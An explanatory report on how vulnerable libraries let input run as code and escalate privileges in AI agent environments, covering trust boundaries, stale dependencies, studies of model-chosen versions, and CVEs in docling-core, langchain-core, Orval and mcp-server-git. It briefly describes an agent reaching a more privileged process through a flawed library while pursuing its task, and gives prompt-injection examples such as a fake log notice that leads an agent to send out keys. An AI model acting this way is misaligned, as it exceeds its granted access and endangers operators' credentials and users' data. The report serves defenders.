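# Privilege escalation through vulnerable libraries in AI agent execution environments

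## What an AI agent's execution environment is and what privileges it holds

An AI agent is a language model that a program has connected to tools, so that the model's output can start actions such as running a command, reading a file or querying a database. These actions take place in an execution environment, which consists of the processes, files, network access and credentials available where the agent's code and tools run. Most of the code in that environment comes from libraries, which are collections of code written by other people that a program loads and runs as part of itself. Libraries often need other libraries, called transitive dependencies, which the installer fetches along with them. A project can contain dozens of transitive dependencies that its developer never chose.

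Some library versions contain flaws that let a specially crafted input run as code. What an attacker gains from this depends on the privileges of the program that loaded the library, meaning what it is permitted to read, change or contact. An agent's environment contains several sets of privileges, and handling a single ordinary request can involve all of them.

### One request, from the model to the outside service

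Suppose a user attaches a PDF and types "summarise this attached document". The message goes to the harness, the program that calls the model, carries out its tool calls and returns the results. The harness forwards the message to the model.

The model takes in text and outputs text, and it has the least authority of anything in the chain. In a system that leaves file handling to tools, it has no account on the machine that holds the PDF and cannot open the file itself. To read it, the model outputs a request for a tool call, such as a command to run, which another program has to carry out.

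The harness is the program that runs the agent. OpenAI's *Sandbox Agents*, part of the documentation for the company's agent-building toolkit, makes the harness responsible for calling the model, routing tool calls, handling approvals and tracking the state of the run. It also suggests keeping authentication, billing and audit logs on the harness side. The harness runs with the authority of the operator, the person or company that deployed the agent. On a company server, it will usually have the API key that model calls are billed to, and it may also have the credentials for a customer database.

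The harness passes the command to a tool process, which is a running program. The operating system runs each process under a user account, which determines the files the process may open. Anthropic's *Code execution tool* describes a hosted service that runs the model's commands on the provider's side, inside a Linux container with one CPU, 5 GiB of memory, no internet access and no file access outside a workspace directory. The user supplied the PDF and the model chose the command, but the command's permissions come from the account it runs under inside the container.

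The command starts a short Python script that extracts the PDF's text with a parsing library, which is code that turns a file's bytes into pages, text and images. Anthropic's container comes with several (pypdf, pdfplumber and pypdfium2 for PDFs, pillow for images). Without internet access, the model cannot download a different library or a newer version, so the script uses whichever version the provider installed. AWS's *Code interpreter preinstalled libraries* lists a similar set for Amazon's hosted service. The list includes openpyxl, which processes spreadsheets, and a transitive dependency, et-xmlfile, described as "XML file handling for openpyxl".

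A parsing library runs inside the Python process, under the same user account and with the same memory and open files. The operating system applies the same permissions to the library's many thousands of lines as to the script's five. Most of the consequences of a flaw in the library come from this shared access. If the process may read the user's other documents, for example, so may the PDF parser, although it doesn't need them.

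When the library reads the file, the kernel, the core of the operating system, checks the request against the account's permissions. The administrator's account, root, passes nearly all such checks. IBM's *What is privilege escalation?* says it has "virtually unlimited access to all programs, files and resources". Containers and virtual machines further limit what the account can reach. Anthropic's *Securely deploying AI agents* explains that a container gives its processes their own view of the files, the network and the other running processes, but shares the host machine's kernel. A virtual machine runs its own kernel.

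To write the summary, the agent may also need a file from elsewhere, such as an earlier draft in the company's cloud storage. The process then sends a network request with a credential, such as a password, key or token. The storage service grants whatever the credential permits and cannot distinguish a request sent by the agent's script from one sent by the parsing library or an intruder's code. OpenAI's *Sandbox security* warns that code an agent generates can use the files, credentials and network of its environment, and that keeping a secret in a secrets manager does not help if the system later injects it into that environment.

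### Shared and separate authority

A trust boundary is a point where data or requests pass between parts of a system that hold different authority. In the hosted version of the example, one lies between the harness and the container. A compromised parser in the container has access to the workspace and the PDF, while the operator's keys are on the harness side of the boundary.

Many deployments lack that boundary. In *Security boundaries in agentic architectures*, written for the cloud company Vercel, Ubl and Arora (2026) argue that an agent, its secrets, the code it generates and the filesystem each deserve a different degree of trust, but that default tooling puts all four in a single security context. On a developer's laptop, the agent's code can then read the keys that open other servers. On a company server, it can read database passwords and access tokens. Ubl and Arora cite no survey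 for their claim that most agents run this way, and Vercel sells a sandbox, a restricted environment meant to confine the code that runs in it. But the mechanism they describe does not depend on how many agents run this way, and other vendors describe the same problem. OpenAI's documentation says that running the harness inside the sandbox is convenient for prototypes but puts it in the same compartment as the model-directed code. OpenAI's *The next evolution of the Agents SDK* (2026) recommends separating them, partly to keep credentials away from model-generated code.

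In every configuration that Anthropic's deployment guide describes, the agent program runs inside the isolation boundary, next to the code it executes. The guide therefore recommends keeping credentials outside the boundary, in a proxy that adds them to outgoing requests. An attacker who exploits a flawed parser in this layout gets into the same environment as the agent program, but may still find no credentials to steal.

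Reading an agent's code is not enough to tell which of these situations applies. In OpenAI's toolkit, developers set where commands execute for each run, without changing the agent's definition. They can run the same agent in a temporary workspace on a laptop, then in a local container, then with a hosted provider. The same library can parse the same PDF each time, but with very different privileges.

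### Code execution and privilege escalation

A remote code execution (RCE) flaw lets someone who only supplies input run code of their choice in the process that receives it. Privilege escalation means gaining permissions that the security design did not grant. *CAPEC-233* (2014), an entry in MITRE's public catalogue of attack patterns, describes it as elevating one's privileges to perform an action one should not be authorised to perform. The two are distinct, but the first often leads to the second. MITRE's *Exploitation for Privilege Escalation* describes the usual sequence: a programming error lets the adversary's code run, permission levels restrict what that code can reach, and the adversary looks for a way past them.

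Code execution by itself gives an attacker the privileges of the process that was running. It is privilege escalation only if those privileges exceed what the author of the input, or the agent, was entitled to. The same PDF exploiting the same flaw can therefore be an escalation in one case and not in another.

Suppose the user made the file and uploads it to a hosted container that holds nothing but that user's own work. The code in the file runs, and the user has gained nothing, since the service will run Python and shell commands on request anyway. The bug is real and somebody should fix it, but no privilege has changed hands. (Anthropic's containers can keep their files between requests for up to 30 days. An operator who reused one container for several customers would change the answer.)

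If a stranger emailed the file and the user only wants to know what is in it, the stranger's code runs in the user's workspace and can read the user's other documents. This is an escalation because the stranger can now use the process's permissions, even though the process has the same account and permissions as before.

If the harness opens the PDF itself, perhaps to count the pages before passing it along, any exploit code in the file runs in the same environment as the operator's keys. Even a paying customer who uploaded such a file would then have far more privileges than a customer is allowed.

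An agent can exceed its own permissions in the same way. An operator might give it only a narrow tool for extracting text from documents. If a flaw lets the agent's input run as code inside that tool's process, the agent can access everything the tool's account can.

*Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reviews the classic forms of privilege escalation. In horizontal escalation, an attacker gains access to another user's resources, and in vertical escalation, the attacker gains root access. In a confused deputy attack, a program with few permissions gets a program with more permissions to act on its behalf. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *T1068 Exploitation for Privilege Escalation* also covers moving from a container or virtual machine to its host.

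Ji and colleagues then adopt a much wider definition for agents. They count any action outside the minimal set needed to fulfil a user's query as an escalation. An agent that sends an email nobody asked for has therefore escalated, even if its account has every right to send email. This definition covers behaviour that operating-system permissions miss, but it is hard to apply because, as they acknowledge, often nobody knows the minimal set in advance. Checking a file permission doesn't require knowing what the user wanted. They also assume that the agent's tools come from a trusted supplier, so their model excludes flawed libraries beneath those tools. A flaw in a PDF parser, for example, involves privilege in the older sense of access to accounts, files and keys.

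The term "privilege" is also used for how models rank instructions. They give more weight to an operator's instructions than to a user's, and more to a user's than to text returned by a tool. *When Context Gets Root* (2026) uses the term "instruction privilege escalation" for cases where text ends up at a higher instruction level than the one it came from. This can change what the model does next, but it doesn't give any account new permissions.

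### Who can trigger a flaw

The obvious attacker is an outsider who gets a file or a web page in front of the agent. This attack can work even when the model does nothing wrong. The user asks for a summary, the model picks a sensible command, and the command opens the file with a parser that has a flaw. Prompt injection differs in that the file contains text that steers the model. Ubl and Arora give the example of a log file containing a fake notice that leads the agent to send login keys to an outside server. That attack needs no flaw in any library, only an agent that follows the notice and an environment where the keys are readable. The two attacks can also be combined, since injected text may lead an agent to open a malicious file that it would otherwise never have opened.

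A user of a shared platform has a valid account and may submit files, but has no right to other customers' data or the operator's credentials. Ji and colleagues test a similar case in a smart home, where guests may leave messages but only owners may open the front door, and a guest tries to reach the owner's controls through the agent they share. Their guest uses words, but a guest could pursue the same aim with a file that exploits a vulnerability in an outdated parser. OpenAI advises separate environments for users who must not share data, and this advice applies to either method.

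The agent can also trigger a flaw while pursuing its task. Anthropic's deployment guide lists model error alongside prompt injection as a cause of unintended actions. An agent that cannot open a file it needs may try another route, such as through a flawed library in a process with more permissions. This can happen without anyone planning it, and the agent may only be trying to finish the job. Ji and colleagues assume in their model that agents do not escalate unless hostile input prompts them to. That keeps the analysis manageable, but it is a poor basis for setting permissions, because a process with too much access has it regardless of why the agent uses it.

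### Honest mistakes and planted code

This report covers vulnerable libraries, which contain accidental flaws. Such a library can work normally for years until an input reaches the faulty code, and the remedy is usually a newer version. A malicious package contains harmful code that somebody planted, which can run without special input as soon as someone installs or loads the package. The remedy is to remove the package and assume that any credential it could access has leaked.

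Defenders track such mistakes by CVE ID, which the CVE Program's *Terminology* defines as a unique identifier for one specific vulnerability. A shared ID lets a library's maintainers, a scanning tool and an operator all refer to the same flaw. Many entries also have a Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) score from 0 to 10, where 7.0 to 8.9 is high and 9.0 or above is critical.

FIRST, the non-profit organisation that owns the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, says in its *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0 User Guide* (2023) that the base score measures severity and that nobody should use it alone to assess risk. The base score does not account for where the software runs, and it assumes the worst case for threat and environment. Public databases typically publish only this score. A PDF parser with a flaw rated 9.8 therefore carries that rating both in a container with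 no network and a single user's file, and in a harness that holds credentials for a customer database. Version 4.0 has separate metrics for damage to the vulnerable system and to other systems, as well as a group of metrics for the particular environment, which FIRST leaves to whoever uses the score to fill in.

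## How outdated libraries enter an agent's environment

Most outdated libraries enter an agent's environment without anyone choosing a vulnerable version. Someone installs a version that appears safe, a researcher later finds a flaw in it, and the maintainers release a fix, but the old copy stays in place. That copy may have been part of a container image, pinned in a dependency file, required by another library, or bundled with a finished product. Agents add another route because a model that writes code also specifies library versions, often from its training data.

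### Base images

A container starts from an image, a packaged filesystem holding a program and the software it needs. *SBOMproof* (2025) describes images as stacks of layers on top of a base image, typically a Linux distribution such as Debian. An operator might take a public Python image, add libraries for PDFs and spreadsheets, and start every agent session from the resulting image.

A container image keeps the library versions installed when it was built. A container started from it a year later has an empty workspace but year-old libraries. Updating a library inside a running container fixes only that container, so the operator has to rebuild the image to fix later ones. The rebuild also has to start from a newer base image, or the new image will contain the same old system libraries.

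Kapelinski, Machado and Kreutz (2026), in *Vulnerabilities, Secrets and Misconfiguration in the Highest-Exposure Docker Hub Images*, scanned 52,895 images from Docker Hub, a public registry of container images, choosing those that the most downloads depend on. Of these, 96.3% contained at least one package with a known vulnerability, and 93.4% contained a critical one. Images updated within the past year had a median of 414 findings, compared with 1,085 for older images. These counts add together the reports of three scanners, so one flaw can appear up to three times, but this affects new and old images alike and is unlikely to explain the gap. The researchers did not test whether an attacker could exploit any of the flaws.

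Flaws in a base image spread to everything built on it. Kapelinski and colleagues traced one flaw in zlib, a compression library, from about 23,000 scanned images to more than 1.1 million other images built on them. An operator who uses one of those images gets the flaw without choosing to install zlib. An image's contents are also hard to look up. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (2026) points out that a build may combine several upstream images and install packages from several ecosystems, and that no single file declares the full set.

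### Pinned versions and transitive dependencies

A project lists its dependencies in a manifest, such as `requirements.txt` in Python or `package.json` in JavaScript. An entry can accept a range of versions, such as 2.1 or later, or pin one exact version. Developers pin versions so that everyone who installs the project gets the same code and a new release cannot break a working program. But a pin also keeps out security fixes until somebody changes the pinned version.

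*On the Freshness of Pinned Dependencies in Maven* (Vikram, Agarwal and Padhye, 2025) measured how often pinned versions are stale in Maven, a Java package ecosystem where pinning is the default. A pin counted as stale if a project was released with an old version of a library when a newer one in the same major series already existed. More than 60% of the projects that used the 500 most popular libraries had stale pins. Moving to the newest version in the series would have reduced the known vulnerabilities in 10% of cases and added some in 3%. The 10% amounted to over 22,000 projects that had missed an available fix.

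Some developers pin dependencies to protect themselves from malicious new releases. *Pinning Is Futile* (He, Vasilescu and Kästner, 2025) found that developers on npm, the JavaScript registry, have gradually pinned more since 2020. It concludes that pinning one's own direct dependencies does little to protect against malicious releases and creates substantial work dealing with outdated, vulnerable and conflicting versions.

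A manifest also lists only part of what gets installed. Of the 236 million dependency links that Vikram and colleagues examined, only 19.5% were direct. In their example, a library called gemini lists the data-processing library jackson-databind in its manifest but receives version 15.0 of guava, a general-purpose library, through another dependency. To get a newer guava, gemini's developers would have to add it to their own manifest, overriding the version from that dependency. An agent's developers can therefore keep everything in their own manifest up to date and still run an old parser. The flaw in docling-core, a document-processing library covered in the next section, likewise depends on the version of one of its dependencies.

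### Copies inside other products

Some products ship with their own copy of a component, and that copy changes only when the product's developers update it. *AI Code Sandboxes* (Andronchik and Lokhmakov, 2026) compared five products that isolate AI-generated code. One of them, E2B, runs code in microVMs (small virtual machines with few emulated devices), which it starts with a program called Firecracker. The default Firecracker version in self-hosted E2B had not changed for 399 days, although E2B had already published newer builds elsewhere. Another product, Arrakis, had last updated its equivalent component in February 2025.

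A count of days does not show that either copy is vulnerable, and bundling sometimes helps. Daytona, a third product, uses runc to start its containers. Its default installation gets runc from Docker's packages, in a version that includes all the fixes from the period under study. An operator who instead installed runc from Ubuntu's archive would have missed fixes for three flaws from November 2025, because Ubuntu considered the changes too intrusive to add to its older version.

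Copied libraries are also easier to overlook. *ORCA* (2025) notes that image scanners typically look for package records in a limited set of likely locations. If a vendor copies a library into its own folder without such a record, the scanner may miss it, in which case any inventory based on the scan will omit it too.

### Versions recalled from memory

A model writing code without tools can't check a library's release history, as a person could, so it must rely on its training data to choose a version. In *Correct Code, Vulnerable Dependencies*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested which versions models choose. They built PinTrace, a set of 1,000 Python tasks taken from the programming question site Stack Overflow, and gave the tasks to ten models: GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V3.2, Kimi K2.5, Qwen3.5-397B, Qwen3-235B, Qwen3-30B, MiniMax M2.5 and Llama 4 Scout.

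The researchers gave each model every task in two prompting modes. In inline mode, they asked for a comment giving the version beside each imported library. In explicit mode, they asked for a separate `requirements.txt`. They then looked up every version in a public vulnerability database as it stood in February 2026.

In inline mode, the share of tasks with at least one library version that had a known CVE ranged from 36.7% (Qwen3-30B) to 55.7% (Kimi K2.5). In explicit mode, it ranged from 21.8% to 44.3%. Depending on the model, 72% to 91% of the CVEs found in inline mode were public before its knowledge cutoff, the date its training data ends, so recency alone does not explain the results.

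This probably happens because models repeat the versions they have seen most often. Three quarters of the version comments for requests, a popular HTTP library, named the same release, 2.31.0. Depending on the model, the median version named was 9 to 31 months older than the model's training cutoff. A release that has been out for years appears in far more tutorials and manifests than one from last month, and people have had longer to find flaws in it.

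Wang and colleagues then tried adding an instruction to avoid versions with known CVEs. GPT-5.4 improved the most, with its share of affected tasks falling from 46.2% to 44.0%. Claude Sonnet 4.6's share rose from 50.5% to 54.8%. The researchers say this is because models cannot reliably connect a version number to its vulnerability records while writing code. A model may have read about a CVE in training and still not recall that it affects version 2.31.0, and the instruction does not supply that fact.

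Supplying the versions worked much better. The researchers looked up each library's newest release without a known CVE, or the release with the fewest if all had some, and put that version in the prompt. The share of affected tasks dropped to between 10.9% and 27.6%. Some tasks were still affected because some libraries had no release without a known CVE and models added libraries that were not on the list.

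The headline percentages include versions that the models did not choose. Where a model named no version, the researchers assumed the latest release, which an installer would normally fetch. In explicit mode, GPT-5.4 named a version for 6.45% of the libraries it used, yet about 22% of its library versions had a known CVE, so most of those must have been latest releases. The task set also included only libraries with at least one CVE on record, which makes the rates higher than they would be for a random selection of libraries.

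Many of the named versions would also never have reached a working environment. In inline mode, installation was the most common point of failure for nearly every model, often because the versions conflicted with each other or did not exist. Only 7.6% to 26.3% of tasks both contained a known CVE and passed the installation and type checks. An agent would probably try another version after a failed installation, but PinTrace did not test agents. It also did not test whether an attacker could exploit the flaws.

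Changes that agents submit to real projects show much lower rates. Singla, Çakar and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Benchmark for Dependency Decision-Making*, examined pull requests, which are proposed changes to a project's code, from 2,807 popular repositories. When agents added or updated a dependency, they chose a version with an already known vulnerability in 2.46% of cases, against 1.64% for people. A patched version was available for 86.58% of the agents' vulnerable choices. Fixing the vulnerability required a new major version for 36.8% of these choices, against 12.9% of people's.

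These are rates per dependency, while PinTrace's headline figures are per task. That explains only part of the difference, since PinTrace's rates per library also exceeded 30% in inline mode. The choice of libraries and the absence of tools probably explain much of the rest. Singla and colleagues caution that the agents and people in their data may have been doing different work.

The number of outdated libraries that agents bring into an environment depends partly on how often they add libraries. *A Study of Library Usage in Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (Twist and Zhang, 2025) found a new dependency in only 1.3% of 26,760 pull requests written by agents. Three quarters of the pull requests that added one specified a version. Pull requests record only what an agent proposes to keep, so these figures can miss libraries that it installs for a single task and then abandons. Those libraries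 can still run code in its environment.

### Agents that can check a registry

An agent with a command line can look up the latest version of a library instead of recalling one. *YUL* (Sharma, Reyes and Monperrus, 2026) tested how often agents end up with current versions, using 60 tasks across six package ecosystems. The prompts asked for a feature and never mentioned a dependency. Claude Code running Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenCode running DeepSeek V4.1 Flash each attempted every task three times, for 180 runs per agent. The study excluded runs in which the agent never declared the library in question, such as when it wrote the feature itself.

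A run counted as stale if the agent's declaration would not resolve to the library's latest release. With Opus, 42 of 146 valid runs were stale (29%), and with DeepSeek, 54 of 139 were (39%).

| Ecosystem | Stale runs, Claude Opus 5.5 | Stale runs, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| GitHub Actions (build automation) | 30 of 30 | 30 of 30 |
| Maven (Java) | 6 of 30 | 19 of 30 |
| Go | 3 of 30 | 3 of 23 |
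| Cargo (Rust) | 3 of 26 | 2 of 25 |
| npm (JavaScript) | 0 of 9 | 0 of 8 |
| PyPI (Python) | 0 of 21 | 0 of 23 |

The results depend heavily on whether the ecosystem has a command for adding a library. In the npm and PyPI runs, the agents mostly used commands such as `npm install` and `uv add`. Given a library's name without a version, these commands look up the latest release in the registry and record it in the manifest, so the model only has to supply the name. In a few Python runs, the agent wrote an open-ended version range by hand, which also allows the latest release.

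GitHub Actions has no such command. Developers automate builds and tests by writing a workflow file that refers to reusable components by version. Both agents filled in these versions from memory, writing `actions/checkout@v4`, for example, when the latest release was 7.0.1. Results for Maven fell in between. Opus looked up versions in the Maven registry in 24 of 30 runs, while DeepSeek did so in 14 and typed most library versions from memory.

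A stale version is not necessarily vulnerable, and the latest release can have a known flaw, as PinTrace's results show. Sharma and colleagues did not check whether the stale versions had CVEs. Some were deliberate choices, such as an old Kotlin release for a project that had to run on Java 7. A tag such as `v4` can also move to later releases within version 4, so a workflow that uses it may still receive fixes. The 29% and 39% therefore measure how often agents missed the latest release, not how often they introduced a vulnerability.

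YUL, the tool the paper is named after, adds a registry check to the harness. Before the agent writes a manifest or runs a package-manager command that pins a version, the harness calls YUL, which looks up each declared library in its registry. YUL blocks the action if a pinned version is out of date, if a range excludes the latest release or if the library does not exist. The agent receives a message with the version to use and tries again, and YUL checks the new attempt too. For instance, if an agent pins numpy 1.26.4, YUL rejects the change and gives the current version, 2.5.4.

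The researchers repeated all the tasks with YUL switched on. The agents' first attempts were again stale in 42 Opus runs and 54 DeepSeek runs, this time out of 144 and 148 valid ones. After YUL's message, 39 of those Opus runs and 52 of those DeepSeek runs ended on the latest release. Like the supplied versions in PinTrace, the check helps by giving the model a fact it could not reliably recall. The harness runs the check every time, so it does not rely on the model to remember an instruction.

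Two of the three Opus failures involved a part of a Rust manifest that YUL could not read, and the third was a deliberate choice for compatibility. Both DeepSeek failures occurred because the model distrusted YUL's message. YUL suggested versions newer than the model's training data, and DeepSeek sometimes concluded that they were invented and that the message was a prompt injection. OpenCode had passed on the message as an ordinary tool error without identifying its source. Claude Code labels such messages as coming from the harness's own checks and tells the model to treat them as coming from the user, and Opus showed no suspicion in its output.

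YUL covers only the libraries that an agent declares. A current library can still bring in an old transitive dependency, and the base image may already be out of date when the agent starts. Requiring the latest release also means accepting new code immediately, which is why some teams delay updates. In the GitHub Actions runs, agents under YUL replaced moving tags with the identifier of one exact version. That made the workflows current at the time, but someone will have to update them again when the next fix comes out.

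### Many packages, small chances

An environment can contain so many libraries that a low risk in each adds up to a high risk overall. Suppose it has 200 packages, close to the median of 205 components per image that Kapelinski and colleagues found, and each has a 0.5% chance of containing a reachable unpatched flaw, meaning one that input can trigger in this deployment. The 0.5% is assumed for illustration.

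Each package then has a 99.5% chance of being free of such a flaw. If the packages are independent of each other, the chance that all 200 are free of one is 0.995 multiplied by itself 200 times, or about 37%. The chance of at least one reachable flaw is the remainder:

1 − 0.995^200 ≈ 63%

The overall chance depends strongly on the rate assumed for each package. It is about 18% at a rate of 0.1% and about 98% at 2%. Removing packages that the agent doesn't need also lowers it. With 100 packages at the original 0.5%, it falls to about 39%.

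Real packages are not independent. Many use the same underlying libraries, such as zlib or glibc (the standard C library on most Linux systems), so one flaw can affect many packages. As an extreme case, suppose the 200 packages form 20 groups of ten, and any flaw in a group affects all ten of its packages. Each package still has a 0.5% chance of being affected, but the chance of at least one flaw in the environment falls to about 10%.

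Packages in the same image also age together. Suppose each image has 200 packages, and the chance that a package contains a reachable flaw is 0.1% in recent images and 0.9% in old ones. A recent image then has about an 18% chance of containing at least one such flaw, and an old image about 84%. If half of a company's images are recent and half are old, the average chance per package is 0.5%, and using that average for every image would put the chance at 63%, too high for recent images and too low for old ones.

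If an operator starts a thousand containers from the same image and gives them all the same kind of work, a flaw that is reachable in one is reachable in all of them.

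## How a flaw in a library turns input into running code

Four classes of flaw can let a library's input run as code. In unsafe deserialisation, template evaluation and command injection, ordinary data mistakenly reaches a legitimate feature for running instructions. In a memory error, the input overwrites part of the running program.

### Deserialisation in docling-core

Programs often save objects to a file (serialisation) and rebuild them later (deserialisation). A file that can hold only text, numbers and lists gives its author little control over what code runs. Some formats also let the file name a class, which is code that creates objects, and supply the arguments for creating one. A library that follows these entries runs code that the file's author chose.

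Docling is an application that turns PDFs and other documents into structured data, and docling-core is the library that defines its document types. The library's `load_from_yaml` function rebuilds a saved Docling document from a file in YAML, a text format for structured data. The function uses another library, PyYAML, to parse the file.

A YAML file can label a value with a tag that gives its type. PyYAML's loaders differ in the tags they accept. SafeLoader builds only plain values such as text, numbers, dates and lists. FullLoader accepts more tags, including some specific to Python. Its developers meant it to prevent files from running arbitrary code, but it failed to do so in versions before 5.4. *CVE-2020-14343 Detail*, from the US National Vulnerability Database, explains that an attacker could run code of their choice with a file that misused a tag for creating Python objects. PyYAML's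 maintainers had already fixed a related flaw, CVE-2020-1747, but only partly.

The hostile code runs while PyYAML is still reading the file, so the application cannot stop it by checking afterwards that the result is a valid document.

From version 2.21.0, docling-core's loading function used FullLoader, which exposed a new set of applications to the old flaw. According to OSV's *GHSA-vqxf-v2gg-x3hc* (2026), an advisory in a public vulnerability database, an application is at risk only if it has docling-core 2.21.0 or later but older than 2.48.4, has PyYAML older than 5.4, and passes untrusted YAML to `load_from_yaml`. NVD published a separate record for this exposure, *CVE-2026-24009 Detail*, on 22 January 2026, almost five years after it published the PyYAML record.

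Changing any one of the three conditions closes the hole:

| docling-core | PyYAML | Who wrote the YAML | Can the file run code? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.48.3 | 5.3.1 | A stranger | Yes |
| 2.48.4 | 5.3.1 | A stranger | No, because docling-core now uses SafeLoader |
| 2.48.3 | 5.4 | A stranger | No, because FullLoader no longer accepts the dangerous tag |
| 2.48.3 | 5.3.1 | The operator, and nobody else could change it | No, because no hostile file arrives |

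Operators should upgrade both docling-core and PyYAML if they can. Upgrading docling-core protects it whatever version of PyYAML is installed, but an old PyYAML remains dangerous to any other program in the environment that uses FullLoader. Upgrading PyYAML protects those programs too, and OSV lists it as a workaround, with the caution that version 5.4 "supposedly" patches the flaw.

The third condition is harder to confirm. A malicious PDF can't trigger this flaw in an agent that only converts PDFs, because the conversion doesn't pass the PDF to `load_from_yaml`. A service that accepts previously saved Docling documents from its users could be exposed. An agent that writes its own Python could also be exposed, because it may call the function on a file it has just downloaded, and reading the harness's code in advance wouldn't reveal that call.

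A fresh install with no version pin will fetch a PyYAML much newer than 5.4, so the dangerous combination occurs mostly in environments with an old pin or an old base image. An operator who updated PyYAML in 2021 and kept it updated was never exposed through docling-core.

Not every vulnerability listing includes all three conditions. The security company Aikido's (2025) entry for the same flaw counts any docling-core version in the vulnerable range as affected and doesn't mention PyYAML. By that test, all 53 releases from 2.21.0 to 2.48.3 are dangerous in every environment. The entry is dated 9 October 2025 and lists 2.48.4 as the fix, which suggests that the patched version was available more than three months before the CVE. This is weak evidence, since Aikido may have edited the page later.

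### Data that langchain-core mistook for its own objects

The langchain-core library is the base of LangChain, a framework for building applications on language models. It often runs in the harness, which has the operator's keys. Its functions `dumps` and `dumpd` convert objects into a form that an application can store or send, and `load` and `loads` rebuild them.

LangChain marks its saved objects with a reserved key. When `load` finds that key, it treats the entry as the description of an object to create. Ordinary data can contain the same key, so the saving functions need to escape it, which means altering the entry so that the loading functions recognise it as data. GCVE's *GHSA-C67J-W6G6-Q2CM* (2025), a database copy of the project's advisory, reports that `dumps` and `dumpd` did not do this, so a user's data could be loaded as a LangChain object.

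The flaw, CVE-2025-68664, affected all versions before 0.3.81 and versions from 1.0.0 up to but not including 1.2.5. According to the researcher who reported it, writing for the security company Cyata (2025), it had existed for two and a half years. The researcher writes that it lasted so long partly because auditors looking for unsafe deserialisation read the loading code, which was working as designed, while the missing step was in the saving code.

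An application could trigger the flaw without opening any outside files. A model's response includes extra fields, such as metadata, and text injected through a web page or document can influence what the model puts in them. If the harness saves that response and later loads it, the file may contain content shaped by an attacker, even though the harness wrote the file itself. According to GCVE, these response fields are the most common route. GCVE lists 12 affected uses of the library, including message history, certain caches and version 1 of an event-streaming function, though version 2 of that function is not vulnerable.

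This also complicates the last row of the docling-core table. A file that the operator's own software wrote is safe to load only if that software kept other people's data from becoming anything other than data.

The best-established consequence is that secrets can leak. Operators often keep API keys in environment variables, which are settings the operating system passes to a process when it starts. Under the old defaults, a saved entry could refer to an environment variable, and `load` would fill in its value. An attacker would still need a way to see that value, which some applications might return as part of the conversation. Cyata also found a class that makes a network request as soon as the library creates an instance of it. That request could carry a secret to an outside server, even if the attacker can't see the agent's replies.

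An attacker could create only objects whose classes came from approved LangChain packages, because the loading functions already rejected all others. Cyata notes that most of these classes do nothing harmful when created. The exceptions could make network calls or access files.

One approved class holds a prompt template, and some templates can run Python when the application fills them in. To run an attacker's code this way, the application would have to load a hostile template and then use it. Cyata found no way to run code through loading alone, though the researcher suspects that one exists.

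The severity scores obscure this difference. GitLab's *CVE-2025-68664* (2025) rates the LangChain flaw 9.3 (critical), while OSV rates the docling-core flaw 8.1 (high), even though the docling-core flaw gives an attacker full code execution whenever its conditions hold. The LangChain score is based on a serious loss of confidentiality, a small loss of integrity and no loss of availability. The docling-core score is based on serious losses of all three, but the attack is rated as hard to carry out, which lowers the score.

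Versions 1.2.5 and 0.3.81 escape the reserved key, so saved data comes back as data. They also change three defaults in the loading functions:

| Setting | Old default | New default |
|---|---|---|
| Classes that loading may create | A broad list across LangChain's packages | A narrower list of core objects |
| Secrets from environment variables | Filled in automatically | Not filled in |
| Templates in the Jinja2 format | Allowed | Blocked |

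The escaping fixes the flaw itself. The new defaults help when an application loads a file that an attacker wrote from scratch, a case that escaping cannot cover. GCVE expects that most users will not need to change their code. An application can still restore the old behaviour, but if it does so for untrusted data, upgrading will not protect it from a hostile file.

### Templates and generated code

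A template is text with gaps for a program to fill, such as the prompt "Summarise this document for {{ reader_name }}". A simple template engine copies a value into each gap. Engines such as Jinja2 also evaluate expressions inside the template, so one template can loop over a list or include a paragraph only for some readers.

A template engine copies a user-supplied value, such as a name, into a gap in the template, but it evaluates any expressions in the template itself. Untrusted text is therefore dangerous when it is used as the template. GCVE warns that Jinja2 templates can execute arbitrary Python code and tells developers to allow them only in data they trust. Some engines have a restricted mode for untrusted templates, though libraries meant to confine code also have flaws.

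In the LangChain case, the attacker's text enters as data. Because the library doesn't escape it, the text becomes a template object, which the application evaluates in a later step. The patched versions block Jinja2 templates when they are loaded, before anything can evaluate them.

Code generators can make the same mistake because they produce programs by filling gaps in a template. *Tracing MCP Security Vulnerabilities* (He, Patel and Wang, 2026) describes a case in Orval, a tool that generates code for connecting to a web service from a description of that service. The description includes a short summary of each operation, written for human readers. Before version 7.18.0, Orval copied the summary into the generated program without escaping it, so a hostile summary could end the quoted text early and continue as program code.

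This flaw, CVE-2026-22785, is easy to miss in a review because reviewers don't expect documentation to run as code. Developers also routinely fetch these descriptions from third parties. Orval 7.18.0 sanitises the summary before using it. He and colleagues also list CVE-2026-23947, another Orval flaw that allows code execution, and recommend version 8.0.2 or later to fix both.

### Commands and paths in tool servers

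Many agents get their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that Anthropic introduced in 2024. An MCP server is a program that offers tools, and the harness passes it the arguments that the model chooses. Developers install a server as a package that someone else wrote, as they would a library, although it usually runs as a separate process and so isn't strictly a library. It has the permissions of the account it runs under.

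A tool server often works by starting another program. If it starts the program through a shell, which interprets typed commands, it builds a line of text and the shell works out where each command begins and ends. An argument that contains the shell's special characters can add a second command to the line. The usual fix is to start the program directly with a list of separate arguments, or to replace the program with a library function that does the same job.

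Running a program without a shell doesn't always prevent injection, because command-line programs accept options, and an option is just an argument written in a particular form. If a server passes on a value without checking it, the program may treat the value as an option and behave differently.

Anthropic's own server for Git, the version-control program, had a flaw of this kind. Before version 2025.12.17, mcp-server-git passed arguments for comparing and switching between versions of a project straight to Git's command line. Where the server expected the name of a version, an attacker could supply an option instead, such as one that controls where Git writes its output. He et al. say that this flaw, CVE-2025-68144, let commands run with the server's privileges. The mechanism they describe doesn't fully explain that result, because an output option by itself would only let an attacker write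 a file. This can still lead to code execution if another program later runs the file. Anthropic's fix sanitises the arguments before they reach Git.

The same server had a path traversal flaw, CVE-2025-68145. An operator could restrict mcp-server-git to one repository, but the server did not properly check the path in each request against that restriction. A path can include steps up to a parent folder, so a path that starts inside the permitted folder can end outside it. The fix first checks each path against the configured repository. As He and colleagues point out, the check has to use the final, resolved form of the path, because the underlying tool opens that form.

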